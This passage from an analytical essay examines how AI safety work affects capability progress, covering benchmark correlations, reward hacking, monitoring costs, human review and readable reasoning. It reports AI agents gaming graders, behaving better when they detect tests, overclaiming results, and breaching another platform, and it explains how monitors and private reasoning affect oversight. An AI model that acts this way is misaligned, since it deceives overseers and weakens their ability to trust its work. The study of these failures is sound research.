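In a separate online exchange, Christiano estimated more broadly that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or less than four days a year.

The estimate starts from what the same number of people would achieve if they worked directly on capabilities. Christiano guessed that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and compute is important. Safety researchers would contribute less to capabilities because they have other goals.

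Safety researchers speed up capability progress by less than 1% only if the average one adds less than a third as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. If progress responds more strongly to extra people, with an exponent of 0.5, the limit falls to a fifth. A contribution that small seems plausible for people who study theory or test models for dangerous abilities, but less plausible for a team that trains a company's main products to follow instructions.

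Averages can also mislead if a few ideas account for most of the effect. Another participant in the exchange argued that safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the most valuable ideas, and cited Christiano's work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas had mattered less than spending money on larger models. In his view, people concerned about safety had sped up AI mostly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 was a deliberate capability advance, so it does not count as a by-product of safety research.

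The biggest gap in the estimate is that it counts researchers but not the investment their work attracts. Suppose ChatGPT raised AI investment by 2–5% and RLHF was responsible for half of that, as Habryka believed. With λ at 0.5, the extra compute would speed up research by about 0.5–1.2% for as long as the increase lasted. A single method could then use up most or all of the 1%.

The estimate also applies poorly to takeoff, because it assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, a safety method that makes each system 10% more useful has the same effect as adding 10% more of these systems, even if only a few people developed the method.

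### Which safety research improves capabilities

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on the overlap between safety and capability. The paper combines chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests, such as maths and general knowledge, into a single score, which captures about 71% of the variation between models on those tests. It then measures how closely the models' ranking on this score matches their ranking on each safety benchmark.

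A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday right and wrong | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
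| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tested in "Safetywashing" largely tracked capability. The title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that making models larger will not solve.

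Later studies broadly support this picture, with exceptions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal were an exception. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

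Some benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. In BBQ, a popular test of bias, a model might read that Maria and John go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or just through poor reasoning, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than it matched scores on other bias tests.

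The choice of models and scoring method can also change the result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent acted unsafely. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe cases equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe cases that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16, although it had been 0.85 in the first nine models.

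These correlations show that capable models do well on some safety tests, but they don't directly measure an externality, because they don't show that research aimed at those tests makes models more capable. A developer could raise a TruthfulQA score by training on similar questions without improving anything else. Still, when a benchmark closely tracks capability, improving the model in general is an easy way to raise its score, so research that targets the benchmark is more likely to have a large externality.

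Work on human preferences is the clearest case of overlap between alignment and capability, because people prefer competent assistants. Ren and colleagues count Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a test of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how likely AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities, treats ratings from the same site as a measure of general capability. Its safety scores correlated only weakly with those ratings (about 0.10), so work on a model's tendency to do harm probably boosts capabilities less than work on pleasing users.

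A method can speed up progress by making AI easier to sell, even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. Resistance to jailbreaks may reassure a bank that wants to use a model, though it does not help the model solve maths problems. Reducing false statements probably makes a model both more capable and easier to sell. Removing knowledge about biological weapons should do little for capability or sales, unless a company could not release the model without it.

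The effect of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, on AI progress is harder to judge. One participant in the exchange with Christiano could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. Another thought it might still lead to better model designs, and Christiano expected the most revealing work to have commercial value.

Nielsen (2025) adds in *ASI existential risk* that developers can reuse the techniques behind safe models to build less safe ones at lower cost. Refusals are easy to remove without losing the ability to follow instructions, so the capability gain can outlast the safety benefit.

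The largest externalities may come from scalable oversight, which is research on how to give AI systems reliable feedback on work that people cannot easily judge. Safety researchers want this feedback to catch subtle mistakes and deception, but it would also let developers train AI on many more kinds of difficult work, including AI research.

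## Reward hacking and unreliability as limits on what AI agents can do

Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever its feedback rewards, including behaviour that nobody wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. For example, a program can pass automatic tests without doing its job.

Reward hacking is a safety problem because the model is pursuing something its developer did not intend, and may be concealing it. It is also a capability problem because an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor) does no useful research if it fakes the results. Training an agent to satisfy a faulty grader also uses compute but teaches it little else.

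### How a flawed grader wastes training

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so if a shortcut earns the same score as a real solution, training reinforces both.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its honest attempts, while a shortcut fools the grader 90% of the time. At first, the model takes the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round reweights the strategies in proportion to their average scores, so the odds of taking the shortcut rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, each round. After five rounds, the model takes the shortcut in 95% of attempts. The average score has risen from 21% to 86%, but real solutions have fallen from 20% of attempts to 1%.

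If the model can already solve the problem honestly 80% of the time, however, five rounds raise the shortcut's share only from 1% to 1.8%. Reward hacking therefore spreads fastest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where training can improve the model most. The rising score can also mislead the developer into thinking the run is going well.

Preventing reward hacking can preserve a model's real skill. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main direction of the weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. They then confined the changes to directions taken from a clean run, much as some methods for reducing the alignment tax restrict safety updates. In experiments on maths problems, the model took longer to start using shortcuts and kept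 more of its ability to do the real task. But the method only delayed the hacking, and it needs a clean run to supply the directions.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives less reason to expect a fix from within the training method. It revisits small test worlds that safety researchers had designed for simpler AI systems, and finds that reinforcement learning does not correct the failures. The paper attributes these failures to the combination of capable models and imperfect measures of success, so better exploration during training may not be enough. In that case, fixing the problem depends heavily on how accurate the grader is. Formal mathematics has an almost perfect grader, since software can check every step of a proof, but nothing comparable exists for judging whether a research idea is promising.

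### How often models cheat

In mid-2025, METR looked for reward hacking in its own evaluations by monitoring the models' chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users would not want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating. Clearer instructions are less likely to help when a model ignores the user's wishes than when it has misunderstood its task.

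*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test of five models from around that time, supports this. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most across the four scenarios, often despite instructions not to. Another AI model judged the results, so the ranking is more trustworthy than exact rates would be.

Cheating has since become less common on some tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from a benchmark, still in development, of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, and almost all of the cheating occurred on two tasks. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

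But Fable 5.2 may also have become better at recognising such tests. On one task, it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

Despite the improvement, Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, and it exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary coding benchmark not designed as a trap. peralice judged that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, and a benchmark full of opportunities to cheat is weak evidence of how often a model cheats in everyday use. Still, the results show how a developer could measure a large fall in cheating without getting an equally large gain in trustworthy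 work.

Anthropic's own tests point to the same difficulty. For its latest system card, a document of test results that accompanies a new model, the company used tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards.) cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how far its test results overstate the model's good behaviour at work.

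### When cheating spreads, and one remedy

A model that learns one kind of bad behaviour in training may also misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reward hacking can waste part of a training run. If it also causes emergent misalignment, the developer might end up with a capable model that it considers too risky to use for research.

One remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an explicit instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when using the model. Developers hope the model learns to behave badly when asked, rather than in general. In a study of this technique, Anthropic cites related experiments in which it prevented emergent misalignment and, when used during reinforcement learning, reduced reward hacking.

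Inoculation takes little effort because it only changes the prompt, but it is not fully reliable. Anthropic found that it may be hard to tell in advance which prompt will work, and that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the effect. Inoculation also doesn't necessarily recover the lost training, because a model that still practises the shortcut gains little skill from the compute, even if the bad habit does not spread. A better grader addresses both the wasted training and the spread of the habit.

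### Why small error rates matter on long tasks

Honest mistakes also limit what agents can do, because they accumulate. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
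| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising its per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it can determine whether people would let the agent work unsupervised for a day.

Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. A strict automatic check makes errors much easier to correct. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that software can verify. The proof checker rejects invalid steps, so a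 mistake delays the work but does not go unnoticed and invalidate later steps.

Reward hacking makes it harder for an agent to correct its own errors. An ordinary bug usually makes a test fail, which prompts the agent to fix it, but a successful hack makes the test pass, so the agent moves on and the error stays. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a hidden error like this, about 10% of 100-step tasks will contain at least one.

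### What time horizons show about unattended work

METR measures a task's length by estimating how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts 14 hours 30 minutes with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the estimate fell to 1 hour 3 minutes. Newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

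Accumulating mistakes explain only part of the gap between the two horizons. If Opus 4.6 had made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is less than a quarter of that. The model must therefore have succeeded at some very long tasks while failing some fairly short ones for other reasons, such as lacking a particular skill. Reducing mistakes at each step would not fix those failures.

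The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons has also grown. For GPT-4, from March 2023, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. By Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 220 times as long, but the 80% horizon was only about 100 times as long. At the average pace between those two models, the 80% horizon would take about another 20 months to reach Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. It could take less, since METR noted in 2025 that progress might be running ahead of the long-term trend.

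The gap matters less when the user can check results quickly and reliably. A 50% success rate can then be enough, because the user can make several attempts and keep one that succeeds. Three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, although the benefit is smaller in practice because attempts often fail for the same reason. Without such a check, the user cannot tell which answers to trust.

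Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody will check. METR derives its horizons from a curve relating success to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through the two figures for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90% success and 9 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is extrapolated far beyond what the tasks can support, and a few faulty tasks could distort it badly. But it shows why a model that can sometimes do two days' work cannot yet replace an employee who does it dependably.

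### Passing tests and doing usable work

Benchmark success rates can overstate what AI agents can do, because automatic tests miss much of what makes work usable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

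About half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers' standards varied, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Even adjusted for this, the models' merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which isn't necessarily cheating but has a similar cause. A model trained only to pass tests is not rewarded for making its code easy for people to maintain. The agents had just one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was not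 statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had led the field when they came out.

Poor code can cancel out the time that AI saves. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster. When an agent attempted some of the same tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

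Better graders now cover more of what maintainers want. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode, a benchmark of realistic coding tasks, with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what would count as mergeable. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the benchmark wrongly accepts bad work 81% less often than the earlier SWE-Bench Pro. Even the most capable models struggled with FrontierCode when it came out. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission gets zero if it fails any essential requirement. As a precaution against reward hacking, a run also gets zero if the agent unfairly looks up the solution online.

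Outside coding, Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best of six models met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task.

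One of the failures would be particularly damaging in AI research. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra capped their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the report could have drawn the wrong conclusion and planned more experiments around it.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models also fell short of the standard for employees, even though two of them led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

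AI agents are nevertheless producing usable work more often. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or made-up facts.

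Gradual improvement can have sudden effects once a model is good enough for people to stop checking a task. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a takeoff model, this kind of reliability gain increases both the output of existing AI workers and the share of tasks that AI can take over.

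### What false results cost AI research

False successes are especially harmful in research because researchers pursue the results that look best. An agent might test 100 ideas for improving training, of which 10 work. If it identifies all 10 but also reports a false success for 5% of the other 90, it will report 14 or 15 improvements, almost a third of them false. If the team follows up only the most impressive results, the false share may be even higher, because a faked result can look better than any real one.

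If nearly all the team's compute goes into following up these results, almost a third of it is wasted. Eliminating the false results would have the same effect as having 45% more compute. With λ at 0.5 in the growth equation, software progress would be about 20% faster. These numbers are invented, and the gain is limited because a team cannot recover more work than it was wasting. But the example shows how a fault in 5% of failed experiments can reduce a team's progress by far more than 5%.

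### Safety research or ordinary product work

Whether safety research deserves credit for removing these faults depends on what would have happened without it. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to remove many of them, since customers complain about broken code and a bad grader wastes expensive training compute. Cognition sells coding tools, so it had reason to build a better coding benchmark even without any concern about catastrophe. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* presents better alignment as a selling point because it lets users delegate work with more confidence. A safety team that improves a grader may therefore deliver the improvement only a few months before a product team would have. Similarly, the people who developed RLHF can claim credit only for developing it sooner.

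Companies have less commercial incentive to fix faults that nobody notices. A customer may never find out that an agent misreported an analysis, and a developer that relies on tests may not know that its model behaves better when it recognises them. Safety researchers have done much of the work on these problems, including METR's monitoring of chains of thought and Anthropic's research on inoculation prompting. If hidden errors stop companies from trusting AI with research, this work could remove a bottleneck. Halstead similarly suggests that "epistemics and alignment" may hold back fully automated coding.

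AI companies use their own research agents. When a false result sends a team in the wrong direction for a month, its managers have a strong reason to prevent a repeat, whatever they think about long-term risk. Companies would therefore put some ordinary engineering effort into fixing even hidden faults once those faults did enough damage. Safety research most plausibly speeds up progress by finding such faults before they cause obvious losses, though nobody has measured how much time this saves.

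Some of the benefit comes from honesty rather than skill. Suppose two agents are each given a project with ten results, where each result depends on the one before. The first agent gets a result right 80% of the time and always admits when it has failed, so it can retry and finish all ten correctly after an average of 12.5 attempts. The second gets 90% right but presents its failures as successes. It finishes in ten attempts, but all ten results have only a 35% chance of being correct. The first agent is more useful here despite being less skilled, and making the second honest would speed up its project without teaching the agent anything new about the subject.

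A model can also become more reliable without becoming better aligned. Stricter graders remove the cheating they can detect, and a model may learn either to do the work properly or to cheat only where it predicts no check. Either would raise its score and, as long as most of its work is sound, make it more productive. The developer could then hand over more research to it, which could speed up takeoff.

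Anthropic's confidence in its models fell as they became more capable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes advances in coding, problem-solving and other knowledge work. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The document still rates the model well below Anthropic's human researchers in ability. As that gap shrinks, letting such a model work unattended would become more useful to a developer, but also riskier if the model had done well on tests because it detected that it was being tested.

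## The cost of monitoring and reviewing AI-run research

When AI companies use agents to do research, automated monitors watch what the agents do, while people check the code, judge the findings and decide which experiments to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors.

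Oversight takes compute and researchers' time that could otherwise go into capability research. But it also lets a developer delegate work that would be too risky to give to unmonitored agents. The net effect on speed depends largely on whether the checks run alongside the work or the work has to wait for them.

### What automated monitoring costs

OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents did not delay their work, because it reviewed each session after the session had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor used a version of GPT-5.4 to review the agent's actions and reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to people.

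OpenAI expanded its monitoring that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

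OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain level. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* identifies that level as GPT-5.6 Sol's. For the stronger Astra model, the monitoring also covers all other use with tools.

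In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. The figure is not a share of the company's total compute. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating a model's attempts counts as inference, but updating its weights afterwards does not.

If a developer used all its research compute for monitored inference, it would need 120 chips to do the work that 100 could do without monitoring. A fixed stock of chips would then do a sixth less work, and with λ at 0.5, a takeoff would take about 10% longer. If monitored inference made up only half of the original workload, the chips would do about 9% less work.

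False alarms also take up people's time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would have 3,100 agent-days to monitor each day. If 1% of those set off a false alarm that took someone 15 minutes to dismiss, the alarms would keep one person busy full time. At 10%, they would occupy about ten people. The false alarm rates are invented, but the calculation shows that monitoring can take a modest amount of people's time if the automated stages are accurate.

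Monitoring can also speed up research if the developer would otherwise not run the model at all, since losing a sixth of the model's work slows progress much less than losing all of it. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, partly to extend its monitoring. If a developer would have run the model unmonitored anyway, monitoring only slows the research, at least until something goes wrong.

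AI agents are also easier to watch than people. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff.

### Human review as a bottleneck

Human review is harder to scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

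Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The figure may be a better guide to the reviewing load, since somebody has to review those lines. If an engineer spent 10% of the day on review in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care per line would take 80% of the day. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

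Researchers must also decide what to do next, and Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. To test whether Claude could help with these decisions, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful as a second opinion, but these results do not support letting it routinely overrule researchers.

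OpenAI's agents also need a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents more recently completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

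Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or he may have been counting help with individual steps that did not speed up the whole process by much.

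The alignment tax includes only the part of this human involvement that a developer would skip if it cared solely about speed. People often step in because an agent is stuck or has misunderstood the task, and software companies reviewed code long before they worried about misaligned AI.

### How review limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much a slow step matters. If people must do a share h of the original work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

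overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of human review. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the review still takes 10 days, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast.

| Share of original time that people must spend on review | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is instant |
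|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Automated review raises this ceiling, and it helps more as agents improve. Cutting human review from 10% to 5% of the work speeds up the project by about 31% if agents do the rest ten times as fast, and by 83% if they do it a hundred times as fast. Safety researchers who made automated review trustworthy could therefore speed up a takeoff considerably.

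The ceiling applies to a fixed number of reviewers. A company can hire more, but they need time to learn the codebase. Agents can also start on the next project while people review the last one, but this helps little if the next experiment depends on whether the last result was right. Agents may also produce more code for each useful result than people did, which would lower the ceiling.

Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful as an additional check. To replace human reviewers, it would also have to catch the bugs they normally find, which the analysis did not measure. A Claude reviewer could also overlook the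 same kinds of mistakes as the Claude model that wrote the code.

Other kinds of checking may be easier to automate. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. If agents can flag the runs that need attention, researchers can supervise more runs.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, has also pointed to an economics paper that applies a similar argument to the whole economy. In the passage he quotes, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human biology limits how cheaply people can verify it. The paper concludes that "human verification bandwidth" will constrain growth. This would follow if humans had to do the verification, but automated review might remove that requirement.

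### The temptation to skip review

Companies can also get past the ceiling by checking less, and the short-run gain from doing so grows as agents improve. In the 100-day project, skipping review would originally have saved 10% of the time. Once agents do the other work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, 10 of them for review, so skipping review saves 53%. If agents do the other work a hundred times as fast, skipping review saves 92%.

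Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of AI agents' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, suggests that skipping review is already common. It found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 agent-written changes that public projects had merged. The sample is small and includes any project with at least 10 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, so it may not reflect practice at a leading AI company. Some maintainers may also have read changes without leaving a formal review.

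Chan and colleagues warn that a company with the capacity for oversight may still not use it, because of cost or carelessness. Automation could free researchers to do more checking, but they might spend the time on capabilities instead. If they stop working with the code themselves, they may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A company could therefore keep a formal review step while its reviewers understand less and less of what they approve.

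In the example, skipping review saves time only if fixing the missed errors later takes less than 10 days on average. Fixing a broken training run could easily take longer. But if the likely harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of a security failure, a company that considers only its own schedule will review too little.

Companies can save much of the time more safely by having people review only the riskiest changes. If these make up a fifth of the work and take a fifth of the original review time, the share in the example falls from 10% to 2% and the ceiling rises from 10 to 50. This works only if companies can identify the risky work in advance and automated checks are good enough for the rest.

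### The cost of readable reasoning

Monitors and human reviewers both get more information when they can read an agent's chain of thought. The model also uses this text as input for its next steps. A different design could pass the model's internal numbers directly from one step to the next, without turning them into words.

Reasoning in internal numbers instead of words might make a model more capable, because words carry relatively little information. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 80,000 bits. A model would not use all that capacity efficiently, but it could keep track of details and half-formed alternatives that are cumbersome to write down. Even without a new design, reinforcement learning might push a model towards a private shorthand if that earns the same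 reward with fewer tokens.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. More than 40 researchers signed the paper, including some from rival AI companies. Quartz's *Scientists from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and Meta warn* says the paper's central concern is that models' reasoning could soon stop being readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that developers could easily lose this readability through their design choices.

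For now, keeping a model's reasoning readable may sacrifice little capability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, need legible reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. It cites research by METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that written reasoning reflects a model's actual thinking more faithfully as tasks get harder. This is encouraging for monitoring AI-run research, because much of that research is hard. But the argument would not apply to a new design with a different form of working memory.

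Less readable designs can be much slower to train. When a model learns from existing text, chips can process many positions at once because all the words are already there. If each step depends on internal numbers from the step before, the chips have to calculate the steps in order.

There is no established figure for the net cost of readability comparable to OpenAI's 20% for monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish standard tests of how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is. To estimate the cost, developers would also need to compare readable and less readable models trained with the same compute. Google DeepMind appears to consider readability worth having in its research agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents control part of the lab's compute and run experiments for the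 next Gemini model, but their reasoning stays visible to people.

Readable reasoning could even speed up research on balance if it saves reviewers time. Suppose people spend 10% of a project's original time on review and agents do the rest 20 times as fast, making the whole project 6.9 times as fast. If agents with less readable reasoning worked another 10% faster, the overall speed-up would rise to 7.1 times. But if their work also took a fifth longer to review, the overall speed-up would fall to 6.2 times. The advantage of readable reasoning would shrink if monitors that inspect a model's internal activity became reliable enough to replace human reviewers.

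## Whether testing before release slows progress or only public access

Developers run many of their safety tests after pretraining ends and before customers can use the model, a period that can last for months. These tests slow frontier capability progress only when researchers have to wait for them before continuing their work.

### From finished pretraining to public release

When pretraining ends, the chips that trained the model are free for other work, including the next pretraining run. The model still has to go through several more steps before release.

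| Step | What happens | Does the next model have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The model learns to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests | Partly: its pretraining can start, but its post-training may build on lessons from this model |
| Tests before staff use | The developer checks whether the model is safe to run inside the company | Yes, for any work that needs the new model |
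| Internal deployment | Researchers use the model for their own work | No: this step speeds up the next model |
| Tests before release | Staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | No, unless they find a fault that later models would share |
| Safeguards for customers | Engineers add filters, monitoring and limits on access | No, unless this takes staff or chips away from the next model |
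| Release | Selected customers get access, then everyone else | Not directly, but sales and user feedback start here |

These steps overlap in practice. A developer can test early versions during post-training, and some staff may use one version while others train a better one.

OpenAI recently added formal tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these alignment tests and the period of restricted use that follows. Tests for misuse by customers can come later, when researchers already have the model. Researchers would also already have the model during a government review just before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the Trump administration was working on such a review process in August 2026, but companies did not yet know how long a review would take.

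### How long customers have waited

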